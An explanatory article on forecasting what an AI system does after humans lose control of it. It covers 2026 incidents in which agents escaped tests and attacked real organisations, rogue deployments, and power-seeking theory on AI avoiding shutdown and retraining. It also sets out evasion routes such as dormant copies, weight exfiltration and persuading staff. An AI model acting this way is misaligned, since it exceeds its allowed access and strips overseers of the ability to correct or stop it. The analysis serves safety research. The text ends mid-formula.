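# Forecasting what an AI system would do next after humans lose control of it

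## What is being forecast after control is lost, and why is it so uncertain?

Researchers and governments use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No such situation has yet arisen. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the worry early in the history of computing, but it became a practical concern when companies began to run AI systems that act with little supervision. If humans did lose control of such a system, the people responding would have to decide quickly whether to suspend an account, cut a network or shut down a data centre. They might not know what the system was trying to do, what it was capable of or how many copies were running. To choose well, they would need some idea of what it would do next, and there is no established method for predicting that.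 Analysts have so far borrowed from computer security, intelligence work, crisis exercises and the study of decisions under uncertainty.

The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools so that they can take many steps towards a task with little human direction. A chatbot waits for the user after each answer, but an agent built on the same model can open a file, run a program, read the error message and try something else. Its operator may learn only afterwards what steps it took.

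Much of the forecasting treats an AI agent as goal-directed, meaning that its actions can be predicted well by assuming it chooses them to achieve a goal. For example, a spectator who cannot follow a chess program's calculations can still predict that it will take an undefended queen, because doing so usually helps it win. This does not imply that the program is conscious or has desires. The assumption is useful where it predicts well, but how well it predicts the actions of current AI agents is disputed.

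### Loss of control and control incidents

The definition of loss of control given above comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. Other writers define it differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts control as lost when there is no clear path to regaining it, and includes cases where people passively cede control to machines, which Bengio and colleagues set aside. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, found no agreed definition and proposed a scale with three levels. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm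 possible, such as human extinction.

Forecasts are most useful in the middle of that scale. After a deviation, someone switches the agent off, and what it would have done next is a question for a later inquiry. After strict loss of control, there may be nobody left to act on a forecast. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) draws a similar distinction between cases where regaining control is extremely costly, in which responders need a plan, and cases where it is impossible, in which only work done beforehand is useful.

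Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Forecasters who look only for an AI system seizing power could miss such cases. For example, a thousand agents could jam a payment network while each tried to finish an errand, and studying any one agent's goals would not predict the result.

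The events that made news in 2026 were smaller. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then audited its own testing and found that, in a handful of its 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations, an error had let its model Claude reach the internet and attack real organisations as though they were part of the exercise (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

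On October 16, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined such events as control incidents, in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "SI control incident", for super intelligence, because a recent executive order tells federal bodies to use that term for AI. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the lawyer Frances Green writes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Control incidents include actions other than hacking, such as moving machinery without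 authority or making payments nobody approved. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The guidance is voluntary and aimed at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The most debatable word in its definition is "uninstructed". An agent that misbehaves because an outsider planted commands in a web page it was reading (prompt injection) counts as instructed, so the definition excludes it. An executive at the security firm Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this a blind spot. He has a product to sell, but from the victim's side he has a point. The exclusion makes sense for forecasting, because a hijacked agent's next move depends on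 the hijacker. But in the first hours, a responder may be unable to tell whether an agent has been hijacked.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long doubted that capable models would necessarily escape human control, think these incidents did not amount to loss of control. According to the Indian Express, their reasons are that the agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there was little evidence the agents had persistent goals of their own. But they conceded that companies had neglected basic controls more than the two had expected.

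METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This falls between a contained incident and loss of control. A company might find and delete a rogue deployment the same day, or might never find it. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

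### Four questions in one

Suppose a company discovers that one of its agents has copied its own model onto a server the company does not own. What the agent does next depends partly on its goal, which might be to finish the job it was on or to avoid replacement, if it has any further goal at all. It also depends on whether the agent can find new security holes or only use published ones, and on whether the server gives it a way to pay for things or passwords to other machines. Forecasters also have to predict how the agent will react when the company starts to cut it off.

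METR organised its first assessment around the detective's terms motive, means and opportunity. Its announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, describes means as what harmful actions agents could take and motive as why they might try. Bengio and colleagues divide the problem the same way. They say loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and permissions. An agent with an account at a cloud computing company has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both.

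Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. An agent may be able to disable its monitor and never do so, and a model with a strong tendency to evade oversight may be too clumsy to succeed. To study opportunity, METR had a person spend three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

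Opportunity is the easiest of the three to establish because much of it is on record. Stix and colleagues based their advice on deployment context, available tools and permissions because they judged that researchers understood capabilities and propensities too poorly to rely on them. But a system may have more opportunities than the record shows. For example, Anthropic wrongly believed it had cut Claude off from the internet during its evaluations. According to the October guidance, operators should expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses nobody has listed.

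The detective's shorthand doesn't cover how the system will react, because a detective usually reconstructs an act that is over, while responders face one that is still going on. A runaway interaction among automated systems ends when someone breaks the link between them, but Gruetzemacher points out that a system working against its operators adapts to what they do. It might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when the emergency measures relax. A forecast that was right when it was made can therefore become wrong because someone acted on it.

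### The dispute over "rogue"

Critics object to describing what an AI agent "wants", and most of all to the word "rogue". Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words like "rogue", "scheming" and "deceptive" can imply intentions that the behaviour may not establish. The behaviour can often be described more plainly as goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives a system an objective that imperfectly captures what they meant, and the system pursues it as given. An agent that must score well on a test and looks for the program that grades it fits this description even if it has no intention to rebel. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that the vocabulary also shifts blame, because companies describe a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a tool that somebody misused when the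 harm is mundane.

Whether an agent is called a rogue or software with a badly specified objective matters less for forecasting than either side tends to suppose. Someone trying to contain an agent that is searching for a grading program needs to know where it will look, what it will try if it is blocked, and whether it will cover its tracks. Those questions are the same under either description, and so is most of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the other relevant capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without making claims about what the system experiences. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* similarly recommends that incident records separate what the agent did from what investigators guess it intended, and that investigators not accept the agent's fluent account of itself in place of the logs.

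This reply does not answer Molnar's point about responsibility. It is also limited for forecasting, because the two descriptions can lead to different predictions about what happens after the task ends. If the agent was only chasing a badly chosen score, it should stop once it has the score or someone withdraws the task, whereas a system with persistent aims of its own would carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the badly chosen score as an explanation of the 2026 incidents. Agents that resisted attempts to stop them, or repeatedly broke through serious controls, would be evidence of persistent aims.

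### Predictions, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecaster might predict that the copied agent will try to rent more computing power within a day. A conditional forecast is about what will happen if a certain event occurs, for example that the agent will move to another host if the hosting company suspends the account. Responders mostly need conditional forecasts, because the condition is usually a step they are considering. These forecasts are also harder to check, because if the hosting company leaves the account open, nobody finds out whether the agent would have moved.

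A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go. Planners use it to test their plans, and it need not describe the most likely course. A scenario in which the copied agent stays dormant for a month may be improbable, but it is still worth writing if it helps planners notice that the company deletes its logs after two weeks. Readers misunderstand a scenario's purpose when they quote it as a prediction or fault it later because it did not come true.

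### Deep uncertainty

Everyone agrees that a die can land on any of six faces and that each has a one in six chance. Weather is harder to forecast because no one can list every state the atmosphere might be in, but forecasters have physical models that work and can check their predictions daily. If it rained on about 70 of the last 100 days to which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, there is some reason to trust their next 70 per cent forecast. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed using the word "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure, to distinguish it from uncertainty they cannot. "Deep uncertainty", a later term, means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes.

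Forecasts of an AI system beyond human control fit that description in nearly every respect. There are no past cases of loss of control, and the nearest substitute is a small and lopsided collection of control incidents. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true figure at over 80. Some of Anthropic's cases dated back to April, and the company found them only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. "We actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is," Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues.

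The counts also can't be converted into rates. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July, but it had left internet access on and some safeguards off to see the most the agents could do. Repeating an incident to learn more is also unreliable because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, a problem raised at a NIST workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The operators of these agents could still step in, so the agents' behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent would do once nobody could.

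Researchers also disagree about how to model AI motivation, and more observation does not always settle the question. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its behaviour in training was consistent with seeking either the coin or the spot, and only moving the coin distinguished the two. A system out of human control is almost by definition in a new situation, so a long record of good or bad behaviour under supervision may fit several motives that would lead to different behaviour once control is lost.

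Values also matter, though they affect the response more than the forecast. Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures include shutting down power infrastructure, and two officials who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether to do that.

Even a forecasting model that describes today's agents well might not stay accurate, because developers replace their AI models every few months. Old weather records keep their value because the atmosphere obeys the same physics from one year to the next. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that the length of task agents could carry out on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but judged that agents still lacked the capacity for the sustained autonomous operation that loss of control would require. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) based its more worrying conclusion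 about rogue deployments on an assessment that ran from February 16 to March 16. By July, OpenAI's agents were dividing up work among themselves across sandboxes that their operators had meant to keep separate.

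## What does theory predict about a system whose goals are unknown?

A forecaster who knows nothing about a system's goals can still ask what most goals would require. An AI system can't finish any task once it is switched off, so a capable goal-directed system will probably tend to avoid shutdown. Theorists have spent almost two decades trying to make that guess precise and prove it. Critics reply that even a sound proof would not settle what a particular system will do next.

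### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this thesis, known as instrumental convergence, its usual form in 2012. His list of intermediate goals, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces, consists of preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and getting better technology and more resources. Later writers added keeping options open, and many now treat all of these goals as forms of power.

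An agent with almost any goal has a reason to survive because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. It also has a reason to preserve its goal. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and its developers plan to rewrite it so that it wants as few as possible. The agent can work out that the rewrite would lead to fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the rewrite. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to acquire them too.

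Bostrom combined this with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a forecaster can't infer a system's goal from its high intelligence and has to rely on instrumental convergence instead. For example, the company that finds a copy of its agent on an outside server could expect the copy to resist deletion, look for a way to pay for hosting and avoid retraining, even without knowing the agent's goal.

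Exceptions to the thesis are easy to construct. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. Many of the jobs people give AI agents also have a definite end and some urgency. For such an agent, the thesis supports predicting only as much resource gathering as the job needs.

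### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom's claim was about "a wide range" of goals, which is too vague to prove. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a precise claim about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. In the paper's model, the world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several next states. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, little beyond the next step counts, and when it is near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A policy is a rule giving an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

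They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, one takes many reward functions, finds the most reward the agent could collect from *s* under each, and averages:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the best attainable total. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

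Those numbers depend on how the rewards are drawn, but the main result doesn't. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. If shutdown had a reward of 9 and some other state a reward of 2, one of the shuffles swaps them. Suppose the options that one action leads to include a copy of the options that another leads to, with different states but the same pattern of moves between them. Under some conditions on how the two regions connect, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. To prove this, they pair each shuffle that favours the second action with one that favours the first, which they get by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

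The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they eventually settle matters. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit. Because this is only one of many places the agent could settle, the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids it. In Pac-Man, getting caught by a ghost ends the game on one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of patterns of play open. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the real score.

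The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally and can see the full state of the world. Turner and colleagues admitted that trained systems in complicated environments are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people, and that in most real tasks the agent can see only part of the situation. They expected their conclusions to apply in these cases too. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, which is the claim people worry about most.

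### Counting outcomes

A smaller case shows why the result holds. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on lets the agent choose among four others. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goal treats how much the agent values each outcome (its utility) as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the five outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so in 4 cases out of 5 the agent must stay on to get the best one. This holds for any continuous distribution, because only the ranking of the outcomes matters.

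Turner and Tadepalli (2022) get a similar result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* for a toy world with one shutdown state and three other places to settle. At least three quarters of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. They suggest that in Pac-Man, as few as one in a million reward functions might favour immediate death.

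Such figures depend on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. The forecaster might decide that the four outcomes of staying on are two outcomes, each described twice. Or engineers might replace shutdown with a sealed environment where the agent keeps running and can choose among harmless activities.

| How the outcomes are listed | Outcomes without staying on | Outcomes of staying on | Best outcome requires staying on |
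|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 | 4 | 4 in 5 |
| Staying-on outcomes merged in pairs | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| Sealed environment with 4 activities | 4 | 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Sealed environment with 16 activities | 16 | 4 | 1 in 5 |

The sealed environment comes from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which calls it Dreamland and has the agents there count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad options. If they accept the conclusion, the danger has an easy fix. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the sheep-counting states are and value them all equally, but then they have given up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

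Part of the problem goes away because an agent can still make choices inside Dreamland but not once it is switched off. Suppose that after an ordinary shutdown the company is equally likely to delete the agent, archive it, retrain it or hand its files to an investigator, and the agent can't choose which. Shutdown is then worth the average utility of its four outcomes, while staying on is worth the best of its own four. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, staying on is better about 90 per cent of the time. Splitting shutdown into more outcomes lowers that figure only if the agent can choose among them. This supports the intuition about ordinary shutdown, but the 90 per cent, like the earlier 80, is not a measured probability.

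### From a tendency to a forecast

Gallow and Thorstad both reject Bostrom's inference that because power would help with most goals, most agents will pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about things besides money. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what it would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, and what else it could do.

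In the small case, the agent can be much less likely to resist shutdown if resistance might fail. Suppose the utilities are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, resistance works with probability *q*, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with something worth 0. The agent resists only if *q* times the value of its best outcome from staying on is greater than the value of shutdown. Since the best of four draws averages 0.8, that happens in 0.8 × *q* of cases, or 40 per cent of the time at even odds of success. Unlike the original 4 in 5, this result depends on the shape of the distribution and on how bad failure is, neither of which a forecaster knows.

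In his own, more general analysis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He proves that in any single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when there are more acts to compare or when one choice leads to another. Sia is then somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to make choices that give her more options later.

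He illustrates the last bias with a game in which Sia is offered a new prize every day and the game ends when she takes one. Today's prize has an even chance of being better than tomorrow's, but only a small chance of being better than all the prizes to come, so she will probably wait. The 4 in 5 figure comes from the same reasoning. But a bias towards more choices differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. Roulette can lead to more choices, so random desires make her more likely to pull the trigger.

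Gallow finds that Sia has no general bias towards gathering resources or improving technology. She might even be less likely to choose an option that improves her own mind, because she couldn't predict what she would choose afterwards. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither. Similarly, the copied agent might be ten times as likely to rent another server as to do any other particular thing, and still be unlikely to rent one tonight.

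Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, responders have less reason to assume that a system will resist retraining as strongly as deletion.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is that trained systems do not have randomly drawn goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles in which he is a criminal. The number of such shuffles doesn't make it likely that he could easily have become one. He thinks the same is true of a system that learns values from reasonably good training. Counting reward functions can forecast a system's behavior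 only if training is about as likely to produce one shuffle as another, and Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may not be.

He also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. This matters a great deal for the arguments about human extinction that he is criticizing, but less to someone trying to delete a copied agent, who mainly wants to know whether the copy will resist.

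The best reply so far is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), which answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Instead of rewards and states, Tarsney uses the set of lotteries an agent could bring about from its position, where a lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it allows every lottery the other allows, and others too. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, since it loses nothing by doing so and may gain. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, practically every such agent will choose the more powerful position and accept at least a small risk to get it.

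Survival fits this definition well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Information gained without giving anything up also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. But most real choices involve giving something up, and then neither position's set of available lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

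His proof compares two positions, which can be illustrated with three outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 60 per cent, which leaves the others at 20 per cent each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets 1 from A and 0.8 from B. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 gets 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B. The copied agent might face a similar choice between scattering small backups, which protect it against deletion, and breaking into one large data centre, where it could do more. Nobody could predict its choice from the idea of power alone, because the better option depends on its goals.

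Tarsney's argument predicts most when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal-directed agent would find that attractive unless its prospects were already excellent or getting it required a very large sacrifice. The argument predicts much less in a world with many strong rivals, where reaching for power is risky and closes off other options. The agents in the 2026 incidents were nowhere near absolute power, so the theory predicts least in the kind of case responders have faced.

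Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems have random goals, but he replies that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This answers the objection about optimality but leaves open which goals training tends to produce.

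Thorstad's trust in training is also less reassuring after humans lose control. A system that has escaped is not a typical product of training, because its training or containment has already failed in some way. But the failure may be narrow. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Someone who had seen this would predict the agent's next move far better by looking for the nearest key than by averaging over all possible goals. Evidence about a particular system's goal should usually outweigh a count of possible goals.

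### Predicting the win without the moves

A system's ability can also make it hard to predict, separately from its goals. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, pointed out that an author can't write a convincing character much more intelligent than the author, because the author would have to come up with the character's ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made a related point about chess. If a club player could reliably predict a grandmaster's moves, she could play them herself and would be just as strong. She can't, but she can still be almost certain that she will lose to the grandmaster.

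Chess players routinely forecast results without knowing how a game will be played. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the points over many games. The calculation uses the results of earlier games and no information about openings or tactics. It assumes that both players want to win and start with the same pieces.

Each of these is in doubt for an AI system that humans no longer control. Instrumental convergence can substitute for the known goal, because whatever the system's goal is, it will probably do better if it is still running and has more resources. Combined with the chess argument, this predicts that an outmatched response team will find the system still running a week later, by some means nobody on the team had thought of. The forecast depends on convergence holding for that system, and Gallow and Thorstad have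 shown how uncertain that is.

There are no past contests to compute a rating from, and an AI agent's skills may be uneven. It may be brilliant at finding software flaws and poor at opening a bank account. The starting position can also outweigh skill. A grandmaster who starts without a queen may lose to a decent amateur, and an agent on one rented server, with no money and no passwords, starts at a greater disadvantage than that.

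Even when the gap in skill is large, a weaker player can often predict a stronger opponent's move if only one good move is available. Suppose the hosting company is going to wipe the copied agent's server at midnight. If the agent knows this and needs to keep running, it has to move elsewhere before then. Responders can predict that it will move, but not how. By closing off a system's alternatives, they may therefore make it easier to forecast as well as easier to contain.

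### Opponents who gain from being unpredictable

An opponent can be unpredictable without being cleverer than the defender, because it may do better by varying what it does. Suppose an attacker can strike one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, and a defender can guard only one. An attack on a guarded target fails. Each side knows the values and chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker's gains, which equal the defender's losses, are as follows.

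| | Defender guards the richer target | Defender guards the poorer target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the richer target | 0 | 3 |
| Attack on the poorer target | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker always went for the richer target, the defender would always guard it and the attacker would get nothing. But a defender who always guarded it would lose the poorer target every time. In the stable solution, or equilibrium, both sides choose at random, in proportions that leave neither able to gain by changing.

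If the defender guards the richer target with probability *g*, attacking that target gains 3 × (1 − *g*) on average, and attacking the poorer one gains *g*. If these gains were unequal, the attacker would always pick the better target and the defender would move the guard there. They are equal when *g* is 3/4. If the attacker goes for the richer target with probability *a*, the defender loses 1 − *a* on average by guarding the richer target and 3 × *a* by guarding the poorer one. These losses are equal when *a* is 1/4. The average loss is then 3/4 per attack.

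So the defender guards the richer target three quarters of the time, and the attacker goes for it only a quarter of the time. An analyst who predicted an attack on the most valuable target would be wrong three times out of four. Raising the richer target's value makes that prediction even less reliable. If it were worth 9, the defender would guard it nine times in ten and the attacker would strike it once in ten. The analyst can give correct probabilities, but further thought won't produce a firm prediction of the next attack, because the attacker chooses at random.

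Military analysts studied problems like this early in the Cold War. In *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949) looked for the best strategies when each side knows the other's capacities but not its choice.

Secrecy reduces the response team's losses in the game. If the copied agent can read the team's messages and learn which target has the guard, the team's best option is to guard the richer one and lose 1 every time, a third more than before. Publishing a forecast of the system's next move, along with the plan based on it, could have the same effect.

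The 3 and the 1 have to be the attacker's values, though, and responders who don't know the system's goals would be guessing at them. A company might guard its customer database while the agent is looking for a file of test answers that nobody thought worth protecting. An AI agent also might not randomise in the right proportions. A defender who spots a habit in its choices can do better than the equilibrium, and copies of the same model may well share habits.

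### What computability theory rules out

Some writers have concluded that prediction is impossible in principle, usually citing *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021). The paper proves that no program can always determine correctly whether running another program on a given input would harm people.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program *P*, we can build a new program that first runs *P*, with safeguards to prevent *P* from causing harm, and then does something harmful if *P* stops. The new program causes harm exactly when *P* stops. A perfect harm detector applied to the new program would therefore decide whether *P* stops, which Turing showed no procedure can do for every *P*.

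The argument is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence, since the harmful program might be only a few lines long. The proof rules out any single method that is right about all possible programs. It doesn't show that any particular system is unpredictable, and people can work out completely what many programs will do, such as one that prints the date and stops. Engineers can also choose to run only programs they know how to verify.

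Responders' questions also usually have a deadline. It may be undecidable in general whether an agent will ever contact an outside server, but one could in principle find out whether it will do so in its next thousand steps by running an exact copy of the program for that long, with the same inputs and random numbers. In practice nobody has the inputs, because they include the web pages, error messages and human replies the agent is about to meet. Still, a method that was right 80 per cent of the time about the agents now in use would be very valuable, and the 2021 proof does not rule it out.

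### Physical and informational limits

Forecasters can also ask what a system cannot do, whatever its goals. Researchers at RAND have taken this approach. Gruetzemacher traces it to a 2025 study in which Geist and Moon looked for fundamental limits on the capabilities of artificial general intelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater then used such limits as a basis for security. Their summary, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, draws the limits from computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world.

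Suppose the model behind the copied agent occupies one terabyte. A full copy would take about 22 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second. If the company cuts the connection after six hours, it can conclude that no complete copy got out that way, even if it doesn't know the agent's goal or how intelligent the agent is. That conclusion would not hold if the agent had compressed the model, sent a smaller one or used another connection, but investigators can check each of those possibilities.

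Computational complexity sets limits based on how much work a problem takes. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion every second would need nearly eleven million years to try them all. This limit applies only to guessing. A system might steal the key or find a mathematical weakness in the cipher, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no such weakness. Information theory gives firmer guarantees in a few cases. If someone encrypts a message with a truly random key as long as the message, and uses the key only once, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the content except its length, however intelligent the reader is.

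A system that humans no longer control also has to forecast, and its forecasts have limits too. In chaotic systems, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends useful prediction by only about three days. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a forum essay, argues that neurons can behave chaotically and raises the question, still open, of whether chaos in the brain amplifies uncertainty from the scale of atoms up to the scale of human behaviour. If it does, no system could predict exactly what a response team will do, and any plan that depended on an exact prediction could fail.

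Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to combine such limits so that a system has only unreliable ways forward. According to Gruetzemacher, the aim is to make it rely increasingly on methods with a substantial chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. This would also make its next move easier to forecast. If the system has no realistic chance of guessing the key and the network link is down, its next attempt is more likely to involve a phone call to an employee, and the company can warn its staff.

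Critics doubt that the protections would hold. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report, points out that human attackers have already defeated many of them. The Stuxnet computer worm reached machines that had no connection to outside networks, and attackers can talk people into carrying a device out of a shielded room or giving away a password. Restricting bandwidth may not help much either, because a harmful message can be very short. These are good objections to relying on the safeguards, but they don't disprove the limits themselves. Sending a terabyte over that connection would still take 22 hours, although the agent could send a password in a fraction of a second.

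Another objection in the essay is that RAND's approach seems to assume slow progress in AI, because it requires operators to re-evaluate their security repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years. This is a serious problem for estimates of how persuasive a system is, because developers replace their models so often. Estimates of how long a file takes to cross a network link are less affected, because that time changes only when someone upgrades the link or shrinks the file.

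## How do analysts infer what a system is trying to do?

Even when responders know nothing about a system's goals in advance, they usually know some of what it has done. An agent that breaks into a company's network and ignores the bank details is probably not after money. Most methods of inferring goals from actions rely on an idea that the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in 1971.

### The intentional stance

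Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of nature to the thing's parts. The design stance relies on what the thing was built to do, so someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

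Suppose an AI agent has to send a client a report by noon and the mail server is down. An analyst who takes the design stance would expect the agent to return an error message, as an ordinary program would. One who takes the intentional stance would expect it to look for another way to send the report, perhaps through an employee's personal account. Dennett considers the intentional stance justified if it predicts behavior well.

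But the stance predicts actions from goals, and responders have the opposite problem.

### Inverse planning

Inverse planning assumes that a system picks means to an end, and asks which end would best explain the means it picked. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed the method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) to explain how people understand one another's actions. An analyst first needs a model of how a system with a known goal would act. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common one, in which cheap plans are more likely than expensive ones:

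P(action | goal, beliefs) is proportional to e^(−β × cost)

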